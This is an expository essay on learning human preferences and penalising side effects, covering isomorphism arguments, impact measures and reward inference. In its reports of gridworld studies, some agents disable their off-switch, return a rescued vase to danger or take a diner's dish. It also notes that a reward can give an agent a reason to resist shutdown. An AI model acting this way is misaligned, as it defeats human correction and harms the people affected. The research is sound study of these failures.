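Even the simulated beginners had a fixed level of skill while the observer watched them. The 2026 paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption and infers the reward of someone who is still learning. Suppose a woman who wants x presses two buttons at random until she discovers the wiring, halfway through the observations. She then presses button a 86 per cent of the time, which brings her overall rate to 68 per cent. An observer who assumes that her policy never changed, and that only x matters to her, will conclude that x is worth about 0.8 to her, when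 it is worth 2.

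## Environments with the same structure and different right answers

The observers so far have all had some behaviour to interpret. A machine that knows only the environment has none, but it might still follow a sensible-sounding rule such as "avoid changes that you cannot undo". A *structure-only rule* like this one decides how to act from the environment alone and ignores what the states mean or are worth. The lamp and the ventilator suggest that no such rule can always be right. To prove this, we need to define exactly when two environments have the same structure.

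### When two environments match

Two environments are *isomorphic* if we can pair off their states, and the actions in each pair of states, so that all the transition probabilities agree. Let f(s) be the partner of state s, and let g(a) be the partner of action a in that state. The condition is

P(s′ | s, a) = P′(f(s′) | f(s), g(a))

for every s, a and s′, where P′ gives the transition probabilities of the second environment. The starting states must also be partners, and the discount factor must be the same. For the lamp and the ventilator, f pairs "lamp on" with "ventilator on", and g pairs one flick of the switch with the other.

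A policy in the second environment matches π if it takes g(a) in f(s) exactly as often as π takes a in s.

This definition leaves out rewards, which most published definitions include. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) include them in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a study of how separately trained machines can cooperate. They show that when the rewards match as well as the environments, matching policies earn the same reward. Joosten and Küfer (2022) prove in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal policies then correspond one to one, but neither result holds if only the environments match.

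Isomorphism is stricter than similarity. Two environments can be similar without being isomorphic, for example if a button works every time in one and 99 times in 100 in the other. Isomorphism is also stricter than having the same optimal policy, which two decision problems can share even when their rewards differ. In Joosten and Küfer's example, a newsvendor orders papers each day based on a forecast of demand. Profits on a day with a forecast of 100 differ from those on a day with a forecast of 200, but if the forecasting errors follow the same pattern every day, the best order is always the forecast plus the same margin. That fact depends on the profits, so nobody could discover it from the environment alone.

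### The argument

The argument has two premises:

1. A structure-only rule gives matching policies in isomorphic environments.
2. Some isomorphic environments call for policies that do not match.

Every rule that uses only an environment's structure therefore gives the wrong policy in at least one environment of such a pair. By the first premise, the rule's policies for the two environments match, but by the second premise, the right policies do not.

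The first premise can be proved by relabelling:

1. Number the states and actions of the first environment in any order.
2. Give each state and action of the second environment the same number as its partner.
3. Write out each environment as a table of transition probabilities, using only the numbers. Because the environments are isomorphic, the two tables are identical.
4. A structure-only rule has nothing but the table to work from, so it returns the same policy for both, such as "in state 1, take action 2".
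5. Translate the numbers back. Action 2 in one environment is the partner of action 2 in the other, so the two policies match.

A rule that uses the numbers themselves, such as always taking action 1, does not reliably avoid this problem. It would give different answers if someone numbered the second environment in another order, but its success would depend on the numbering. If the two environments had identical tables, the rule would still fail in one of them.

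Game theorists have often treated indifference to labels as desirable. Treutlein and colleagues trace the idea to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who required that the solution of a game not depend on arbitrary names. This is more reasonable in a game, where the payoffs are part of the structure, but it can still leave players worse off. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' examples, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Without labels, nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, and players who choose among them at random match only one time in nine, so they do better by both pulling the tenth. People can solve such problems by using what the options mean. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend if you had lost each other in New York,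 which people can answer only because some places in the city stand out.

### An object on a belt

The second premise is a claim about what is good, and one pair of environments is enough to establish it. Suppose a machine can either move an object from a conveyor belt to a table or let it reach the end of the belt. In one environment, the object is a vase that will fall off the end and break if the machine leaves it. In the other, it is a dish of sushi, and a hungry diner is waiting at the end. The two environments are isomorphic, since each has one choice with two outcomes, but the machine should remove the vase and leave the sushi.

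Score a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0, and let the rule remove the object with probability q.

| Object | Score for removing | Score for leaving | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 1 − q |
| Dish | 0 | 1 | q |

The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. No structure-only rule can therefore have a worst case below ½, and tossing a coin achieves exactly ½ in both settings. The same bound holds for a reward and its reverse, because the scores for the dish are those for the vase reversed.

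If the vase is worth ten times as much as the meal, the regrets become 10(1 − q) and q. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is then about 0.91, when the machine removes the object ten times in eleven. If instead the original scores apply but nine belts in ten carry vases, a machine that always removes the object has an average regret of only 0.1. Both improvements use information that is not in the environment, because somebody has to know that the valuable object, or the common one, is the one that belongs on the table.

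The pair is adapted from two gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares) in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). As published, the two are not isomorphic and their rewards differ. In the Vase world, the episode lasts 20 steps and the agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, so it is already rewarded for rescuing the vase. In the Sushi world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish.

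### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. At the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Can the robot undo the spill?

If only the rough amount of water matters, it can easily dip the bucket back in and fill it. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of difficult work, and recovering the same molecules would be impossible. Armstrong gives three versions of the story that make these differences matter:

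- It is just a bucket of water.
- Someone has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process.
- It is the water from the last bath that a woman's adored husband took before he died.

The robot's model of the pool and the bucket can be the same in all three versions. The robot is allowed to kick the bucket in the first version but not in the third.

Armstrong argues that going round the bucket every time fails as a general policy, even though it looks safe and would take only a few seconds in this story. Almost everything we do is irreversible in some respect, and for any action we could invent someone who would consider the change a disaster. A robot that avoided every action that might be terrible by some standard would never act. Sometimes it will even have a duty to kick the bucket, because nobody cares about the water and something important is on the other side. Whether kicking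 is forbidden, allowed or required depends on what people care about.

Victoria Krakovna, the lead researcher on the gridworlds, commented that an impact measure that uses no information about human values cannot distinguish a bucket that matters to someone from one that does not. She considered this the main point and the molecules a distraction from it. Armstrong called her comment an excellent summary.

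### Penalties for side effects

The dispute arose because researchers had proposed measures of just this kind. A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room is unlikely to list everything it should not break on the way. The proposals add a general penalty for changing the world, so that the agent's total reward at each step is

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline state)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. The baseline is a state used for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues consider three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

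There are two main measures of deviation. *Relative reachability* penalises the agent for making states harder to reach. Let reach(x, z) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to z, or 0 if there is no route. If chance affects the route, reach is the highest average of γᴺ that any policy achieves. If c is the current state and b the baseline, the deviation is the average over all states z of

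max(reach(b, z) − reach(c, z), 0)

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let V_r(x) be the highest long-run reward that the agent could obtain from state x if its reward function were r. The deviation is the average over all the auxiliary functions r of

|V_r(b) − V_r(c)|

The measure counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), who introduced it in *Conservative Agency*, wanted to penalise an agent for avoiding its off-switch, and avoiding the switch increases what the agent can achieve.

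Relative reachability uses only the environment, so the argument applies to it. Suppose the machine at the belt can put the object back after removing it, and γ is 0.9. The object has three possible states: on the belt, on the table, and at the end of the belt, from which it cannot return. With no task reward, the penalties for the first move are as follows.

| Baseline | Penalty for removing | Penalty for leaving | The machine | Right for |
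|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.06β | 0.63β | removes the object | the vase |
| Inaction | 0.06β | 0 | leaves the object | the dish |

For example, the penalty for leaving under the starting-state baseline is 0.63, the total loss of reach divided by the three states. From the belt, the machine can stay where it is (reach 1) or get the object to the table in one step (reach 0.9). Once the object is at the end, both figures are 0, so the losses add up to 1.9.

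On the first move, the stepwise baseline gives the same result as the inaction baseline. Changing β changes the size of the penalties but not which one is smaller. Each baseline handles one object correctly and the other wrongly, and nothing in the calculation identifies which object is on the belt.

The argument still applies if we choose the auxiliary rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues do. If the random choice treats all states alike, the average penalty is the same in isomorphic environments.

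### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure in the Sushi and Vase worlds and in a third world, Box, where a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

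| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the diner's dish | succeeds | succeeds |
| Inaction | succeeds | saves the vase, then puts it back to break | succeeds |
| Stepwise inaction | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent prevents the diner from eating because eating is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent collects its 50 points for rescuing the vase but keeps incurring a penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. It then puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. A cruder measure, based only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline state, failed in the Box world with every baseline. Any push makes the original state unreachable, so the agent receives the maximum penalty whichever way it moves the box.

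Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, where the possible failures were jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent using attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests. The agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline disabled the off-switch and put the vase back. They attribute both failures to the choice of baseline and to counting only losses, and expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

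As few as five random auxiliary rewards kept the agent from jamming the crate. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to larger simulated worlds, where a single random reward was enough to avoid many side effects. This success does not conflict with the argument, because harmful actions in these worlds also remove options that are useful for many purposes, so an agent that protects its options usually protects what people value. The vase and the dish are different because the options are the same in both settings but the values are opposed.

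The stepwise baseline's perfect score in the table also depends on the 50 points for rescuing the vase. Without them, the agent would have no reason to touch the vase and would let it break, as it does the dish.

### Where the value judgements enter

Turner and colleagues explain that a designer who chooses a baseline is judging what is already in good order. The starting state suits a world that somebody has arranged well, and the inaction baseline suits one whose existing processes are good. The stepwise baseline suits a world in which other people keep adjusting things in response to the agent's actions. The agent should leave the belt alone in a restaurant, where it is a good process, but not in a room where it is carrying a vase towards the floor.

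Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing at any moment. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference, so the stepwise baseline gives no penalty for it.

Undoing one's own action can be right in one environment and wrong in another. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping and should then shut it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt should not put it back. An agent has a reason to undo both actions under the inaction baseline and neither under the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to mark which effects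 are part of the goal, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. That would work because the designer would then have told the agent that an intact vase is good.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such a reward may be high enough to make the agent ignore other damage. The reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since it would then stop receiving the reward.

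Weighting the states is another way to put values in. Relative reachability counts every state equally, but Krakovna and colleagues end their 2018 paper by observing that people value access to some states much more than to others. In the belt example, the weights can change which action gets the lower penalty. With the starting-state baseline and all the weight on the table state, the penalty is zero for removing the object and 0.9β for leaving it. With all the weight on the end of the belt, the penalty is 0.09β for removing it and zero for leaving it. Anyone who knows whether the object is a vase or a dish can easily choose the right weights.

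The description of the states matters as much. Kicking the bucket is reversible if the robot's model of the pool includes only the amount of water, but irreversible if the model includes every molecule. An answer in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* points out that with a very fine description, random reward functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting the description to what people can see would remove that problem but would leave out invisible poisonous gas. The answer concludes that it may be impossible for a measure of impact to be both useful and free of values. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* likewise observes that talk of side effects requires a goal and a way of dividing the world into separate effects.

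Adjusting β cannot replace these judgements, as an example from Lindner and colleagues shows. A machine runs a chemical plant and gets a reward for output, minus β times the mass of waste it releases. Some of the reactions it can choose produce toxic waste, and others produce harmless waste such as oxygen. Suppose that two reactions produce goods worth 10, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. The machine scores them at 10 − β and 10 − 3β, while shutting down scores 0. For any β between 0 and 10, it chooses the poison, and above 10 it closes the plant. No value of β makes it prefer the oxygen, because the penalty depends on mass rather than harm. Penalising toxicity instead would fix the problem, but somebody has to know that poison is bad for people to make that change.

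Recent work on language models that act as agents still depends on the same judgement. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing these agents, and less often by training them. In one such test, *HarvestBench* (2026), an agent can avoid killing animals if it uses extra fuel, although its instructions never mention the harm. The designers decided that the deaths count as harm and measured how much extra fuel the agents would use to avoid them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but accepts any scoring function in place of the auxiliary values. It adjusts the strength of the penalty during use to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

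### When behaviour matches too

Watching people would often reveal the right answer in the belt example. A diner who picks up chopsticks as the dish approaches probably wants to eat it. But people in two different settings can also behave in exactly the same way.

Maya and Tom have identical kitchens, each with a cupboard that contains liquorice. Neither ever opens the cupboard. Maya knows what is inside and dislikes liquorice. Tom loves liquorice but believes the cupboard contains cleaning products. A household robot that knows both kitchens perfectly and has watched both people for years has the same information about each person. Yet it should bring Tom the liquorice and leave Maya's where it is.

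Suppose getting the liquorice is worth 1 to Tom and −1 to Maya, and the robot brings it to each with the same probability q. Its regret is 1 − q with Tom and q with Maya, so its worst-case regret is again at least ½. The proof is the same as before, except that the table the rule works from now includes the person's policy as well as the transition probabilities. Two people with different desires can still have the same policy if their beliefs also differ, just as four men with different beliefs pressed the same button equally often.

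More sophisticated inference does not distinguish Maya from Tom on this evidence. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their movements around a simple simulated town. When the movements do not determine the preferences, the program returns the same range of explanations that human observers give. That range would include both dislike and ignorance in the case of the cupboard. The robot also cannot count on Tom to find out for himself. The guarantees in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cover people whose average regret shrinks to zero, or who settle into softmax choice based on the true values. Tom does neither, because he misses the liquorice every day and never looks.

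The cupboard example shows that the argument about structure is also an argument about ambiguous rewards, because relabelling turns the vase and the dish into a single environment with two possible reward functions. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, knowing only the environment leaves every reward function in one large class, and observing behaviour divides that class into smaller ones. Watching the diner would probably separate the rewards for the vase and the dish, but Maya's and Tom's reward functions stay in the same class as long as the robot does not know what they believe.

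## What must be added to structure and behaviour

Tom's sister could tell the robot in one sentence that he loves liquorice, something it could not learn even by watching him for years. Researchers disagree about how much information of this kind a machine needs, and about whether it has to come from people.

### A fuller description of the world

Donald Hobson, replying to Stuart Armstrong's story about the robot and the bucket, suggests looking at what happens to the water later. Suppose someone will tip one of two identical buckets into a swimming pool and the other into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the balance of salts is slightly wrong. Once the description includes what later happens to the water, the two environments are no longer isomorphic, and a rule that uses only structure can treat them differently.

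Hobson sketches such a rule, based on quantities that help predict the near future, such as the total energy of a system or the positions of its largest objects. A number made by scrambling the positions of all the atoms would be useless. The robot has an hour to act and a second hour in which it could undo the action. The action counts as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring the predictive quantities close to what they would have been had it done nothing. In a simpler version, an effect is significant if it predictably moves a lot of energy. This version lets the robot shuffle a pack of cards that is already well shuffled, but not twitch its elbow in exactly the way that causes a hurricane.

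The rule protects the reactor without anyone having to say that explosions are bad. It works because most large explosions are unwanted. But a demolition firm's planned explosion can release as much energy as an accident, and a robot should set off only the planned one. The rule also fails to protect the bath water that belonged to the widow's husband, because replacing it moves almost no energy, yet she would be heartbroken. Armstrong replies that purple-tinted alcohol will do if we just need a liquid, but no substitute will do for the widow.

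Michael Cohen, another participant in the discussion, argues that attainable utility can already distinguish water that is easy to replace from water that is not. Few auxiliary reward functions depend on particular atoms, so if the robot can easily mix the same salts again, spilling the water reduces attainable utility only slightly under most of them. If the mixture is expensive, the reduction is larger. This is a good answer for the industrial bucket, whose contents are useful and hard to replace. But the bath water is useful for almost nothing, so an average over many purposes gives it almost no weight.

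Even a complete physical description of two environments, including the widow's memories, would not by itself determine the right conduct in each. If what people want depends on physical facts about them, the descriptions would differ whenever the environments call for different conduct. That difference would allow a rule to give different answers, but would not make those answers right. One rule could use the descriptions to spare the widow's water and kick the ordinary bucket, while another could use them to do the reverse. Both rules are consistent with every physical fact. Preferring the first requires recognising the widow's memories as a reason to leave the water alone.

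### Keeping the machine from taking power

Turner, one of the researchers who introduced attainable utility, replies that Armstrong has misunderstood its purpose. Turner wants it to stop a machine from catastrophically taking power away from people, so that they can still get the machine to do what they want. Turner is not trying to make it work out what people care about. In the bucket story, the robot would walk round the bucket, and Turner sees no real risk in that.

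With this aim, some mistakes matter much more than others. Suppose a household robot finds a set of car keys on a table. In one house, the owner has left them there so that the robot can fetch the shopping. In another, the owner has forgotten them. Taking the keys gives the robot the same new abilities in both houses, so a strong enough penalty on changes in its abilities stops it from taking them in either. This is a mistake in the first house, but the owner only misses an errand and can change the robot's settings. If a missed errand counts as a loss of 1 and a machine that nobody can stop counts as a loss of 1,000, it is better for the robot to err by leaving the keys.

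The isomorphism argument still applies, since the robot is wrong in one of the two houses. Its caution limits the damage because losing control of a machine is far worse than missing an errand. Nearly everyone would agree with that, but it is still a judgement about what matters. The robot also can't be this cautious about everything because, as Armstrong points out, it would then never act.

### Some human preferences, but not all

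Krakovna accepts that a measure of impact has to depend on human values to some extent. A designer can express them through the weights on different states, as in the belt example, or through the size of the penalty, which should be small if the robot must cross the pool to put out a fire. Krakovna asks only that the measure require less information about these values than a machine would need to learn everything a person wants.

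Armstrong replied that they were then in full agreement. In his view, low-impact methods require some human preferences, because only these distinguish the buckets, but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree about what counts as a small effect. For example, a monk and a property developer may want different things for a valley, but neither would call flooding it a small effect.

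Neither of them measured how much information is enough. One yes-or-no answer is enough to decide what to do with the object on the belt, but a house contains thousands of objects. To avoid asking thousands of questions, Krakovna suggests inferring the preferences from the state the machine finds the world in.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A delicate vase in a busy room is unlikely to stay intact for long unless people take care of it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs only one state and no record of actions. A woman called Alice has been acting in a room for some time when a robot arrives. The robot knows how the room works and has a list of features that Alice might care about, such as broken vases and carpets. It then infers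 her reward as follows:

1. Guess a weight θ for each feature.
2. Assume that Alice follows the soft version of the softmax rule, and work out how likely she is to take each possible path through the room.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the state the robot has found, s₀. This gives p(s₀ | θ), the probability of finding the room like this if Alice has those weights.
4. Adjust the weights to increase that probability, and repeat.

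A calculation shows why this works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and each time could walk over the vase or just as easily go round it. If she does not care about the vase, she goes round it half the time, and its chance of surviving all ten trips is 1 in 1,024. If she cares enough to go round it 99 per cent of the time, its chance of surviving is about 90 per cent. An intact vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares.

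The robot's instructions leave something out. The robot adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the reward in those instructions. The table compares this method with three others in small gridworlds.

| World | Follows instructions only | Penalises any change | Relative reachability | Infers from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
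| Fragile toy train on a track | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions mention it | succeeds | succeeds if penalty is small | succeeds if penalty is small | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit it | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

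The apple and battery worlds show how this method differs from penalties for side effects. Using up a battery is irreversible, so a penalty discourages it. A robot that infers Alice's preferences sees that one battery is gone and the train is still running, and concludes that she wants the train to run. It also wrongly concludes that she dislikes batteries, because wanting to get rid of them would have led to nearly the same state as wanting to keep the train running.

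In the last world, Alice would never have gone near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learns nothing about whether she cares, and breaks the vase. It does better if it does not know where Alice started, because it then considers starting points from which the vase would have been in her way, and takes the vase's survival as a sign that she cares about it.

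The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been there. If it thinks she has had 100 steps to collect two apples, when she has had far fewer, it concludes that she cannot care much about apples. Knowing how the world works matters just as much, because a robot that did not know that grass grows would take an overgrown lawn for something Alice had worked to achieve. People also want some things that they did not bring about. As Shah and colleagues point out, the air contains oxygen despite what people do, so the method would not infer that we want it there.

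Listing every possible path is feasible only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead simulate backwards from the observed state to guess what the person did. They then simulate forwards from the start of that guess, using the current estimate of the reward, and compare the two simulations. Suppose the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken. The vase is intact in the backward simulation, because the robot found it intact, but Alice breaks it in the forward simulation. The program therefore lowers its estimate of how much she likes broken vases.

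The program learned to make a simulated cheetah balance on its front leg from a single snapshot of the balancing, which included the speed of each joint. Its reward had to be a weighted sum of features it had learned beforehand. Without a restriction of this kind, it would probably have learned to reward only the exact state in the snapshot, which resembles the degenerate reward for doing whatever one does. Lindner and colleagues also give an example of a misleading state, in which Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so one cannot tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

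The state of a room is useful evidence because it takes no effort to collect. But it results from people's past behaviour, so a robot cannot learn more about their wishes from it than from a complete record of that behaviour. Maya's and Tom's cupboards both contain an untouched packet of liquorice, so a robot that inferred wishes from the state of a room would draw the same conclusion about both people.

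### Normative assumptions

The method also assumes that Alice is fairly good at getting what she wants. If she had been trying to break the vase but was consistently terrible at it, the vase would also be intact. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out this explanation. The observer has to rule it out with a normative assumption, which *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* defines as one that distinguishes between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy.

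One example is the assumption that people express regret accurately. Suppose the man at the two buttons presses a, reaches x and says that he would have regretted pressing b. If we believe him, we can conclude that he does not dread x. His statement alone does not prove this, because a man who always picks the worst option might also always say the opposite of what he means. But once we trust what he says, Occam's razor becomes more useful, because explaining a man who is truthful but always presses the wrong button takes one kind of planner for speaking and another for pressing, while explaining a man who is competent at both takes only one.

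People make assumptions like this all the time, and often make the same ones. *Normative assumptions: regret* gives the example of anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay. Almost everyone calls it a bias rather than something people value. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people cannot have learned these shared assumptions from observation, and hope that a small number of them would allow a machine to learn the rest from data.

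Children learn what counts as a mistake by listening to adults, but a child who learns this way already treats what adults say about mistakes as largely true, which is itself a normative assumption. A more serious difficulty is that people agree most readily about cases like anchoring, where little is at stake. They agree less about the cases where a machine would most need the answer, such as whether the woman who buys cigarettes every day is making a mistake.

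Another possible assumption is that people make the best use of limited brainpower, so many apparent mistakes are sensible shortcuts, at least in the surroundings in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this treats people's goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for. The two differ, since someone who uses contraception can have fewer children without failing to get what they want.

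Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision, as with the poker player who wants either Bob's money or his affection. They write her reasoning under each motive as a short program. The first, for money, calls Bob's bet if her estimated chance of winning is above one half, and the second, for affection, calls if it is below. The programs distinguish the two motives only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance.

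A brain has no such labels. If we relabel the second program's number as the chance of losing, that program also calls when its number is above one half. An observer who could see every step but did not know what the steps referred to would be like the machine that cannot tell a vase from a dish of sushi.

According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Armstrong's later work starts from "partial preferences", simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental picture the person had at the time. He sorts them into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down. If the smoker wishes she did not want cigarettes, that wish helps to decide how much her craving counts. Giving the higher level this authority is another normative assumption, and some people would reject it.

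### What comparisons reveal

The most common way to ask people what they want is to show them two options and record which they choose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for language models, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward to these choices, often with the Bradley–Terry model. This model is softmax choice between two options, so the log odds of choosing one answer over the other again give the difference in their rewards.

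In the two-button example, an observer could find out whether the man wants x or only likes pressing button a without any rewiring. The observer could ask him to choose between being in x and being in y, with no buttons involved. He chooses x 88 per cent of the time if he wants x, and half the time if he only likes pressing button a.

The choices still do not determine the level of the rewards, and the scale of the rewards depends on the rater's noise. Raters of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward for every answer to one prompt changes none of their choices. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary constant, much as each state does under softmax choice. The constant does not affect which answer to a prompt has the highest reward, but the rewards cannot be used to tell whether the model handles one prompt better than another.

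Combining the choices of different people can also produce a preference that none of them has. Suppose 60 per cent of raters strongly prefer A, 40 per cent strongly prefer B, and each almost always chooses their favourite. A model that treats them as one person infers a weak preference for A, with a reward difference of 0.41 (the natural log of the 60 to 40 odds).

Comparisons do not remove the ambiguities about rationality and belief either. A rater who reliably chose the option they liked less would produce the same data as a rater with the opposite tastes. A rater may also prefer a false answer because it sounds convincing. Developers assume that raters mostly choose what they consider better and know enough to judge.

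The robot can find out what Tom wants by telling him that there is liquorice in the cupboard and asking whether he would like some. This corrects his belief before he answers, which watching him did not do. The robot has to assume only that Tom believes what it tells him and means what he says. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that when a robot's instructions conflict with what it has inferred from the room, it might tell Alice about the conflict and ask.

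### Learning from cases where the reward is known

Schwarzer and colleagues' method, Supervised Reward Inference, learns from tasks with known rewards. For each task, the data contain examples of behaviour and a separate sample of states labelled with their rewards. One neural network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task. A second uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions.

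They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or move an object to it. The training data usually covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. A score of 1 means the arm or object ended at the goal, and a score of 0 means it got no closer than it was at the start.

In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the place where the object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the demonstrator scored zero or less. In another test, the demonstrator circled the wrong point. The robot still scored 0.93 on reaching, compared with 0.96 with the true rewards, because the errors followed a pattern that the network could learn to reverse. The method also came close to the maximum score in the mazes that Shah and Gundotra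 used to study biased demonstrators.

Inferring a reward from labelled states requires many labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score for moving an object fell to 0.02. When the labelled states did not cover everything the robot might try, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot could exploit.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method predicts the average reward among all the cases that fit the observed behaviour. Planning with this average gives the highest expected reward achievable from the same evidence, but the result can still be wrong for a particular person. Suppose that, of every 100 people who never open the cupboard, 70 dislike liquorice (a reward of −1) and 30 love it but do not know it is there (a reward of +1). The method predicts −0.4 for everyone, so the robot leaves the liquorice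 where it is, even for Tom, who loves it.

The normative assumption is now in the labels. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward, so the labels are correct by definition. Outside a simulation, someone has to decide in which situations people's rewards are known, which is easier for driving than for a career or a marriage. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable, which few would dispute.

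### Language models as a source of human judgement

Machines can now supply some of the labels. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes robotics research in which a vision-language model, a program that handles both images and text, replaces the person who compares two attempts at a task. The paper warns that a picture of the final state usually does not show how the robot moved. For example, two pictures of a cup on a shelf may look the same even if one robot swung the cup past somebody's face on the way.

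Models trained on human writing can use the names of things, which the isomorphism argument deliberately removes. Their training text includes a great deal about broken vases, hungry diners and grieving widows, so they can make a good guess about what people in each setting would want. The value judgements missing from structure and behaviour come from the people who wrote that text.

A language model helps most when a person's wishes are typical and the description includes what matters. If the only information is that there is a bucket of water by the pool, the model will probably treat the water as ordinary. In the kitchens example, the model can estimate how many people like liquorice, but not whether Tom does.

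Smart and colleagues are wary of using models in place of people. In the papers they reviewed, researchers justify this by calling human raters slow, expensive or unreliable, and some take no human input at all when deciding what a model should aim for. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans", and fear that it will remove ways for people to contest the values built into these systems. For example, if 60 per cent prefer A, and a model learns the averaged preference and then rates the next model's answers, the other 40 per cent have no further chance to object.

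### Inferring some values from others

Even perfect observation covers only the situations a person has been in. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. Yet we can predict that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want one either, because a scorpion threatens other things that almost everyone values, such as health.

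In this account, an outcome o has a value of its own, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus that expected value if o does not occur. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The expected value is −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she thought she was immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her.

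De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam getting her vaccine that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A machine acting on this inference would offer her injections even after the vaccine had stopped working. The twin reward made the same error by attaching the value of x to the button that led there. The standard mathematics can represent the difference between immediate reward and long-run value, but Miriam's choice alone does not show whether she finds vaccination rewarding in itself or values it for what it leads to.

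This approach adds a model of what people think leads to what, and assumes that they value means according to their ends. A machine can then extend known values to new situations, including disasters that have never happened, but it cannot infer the ends from scratch. Miriam's value of 1.5 also fits a woman who values flu at −30 and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by only 5 percentage points, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can still explain the same value.

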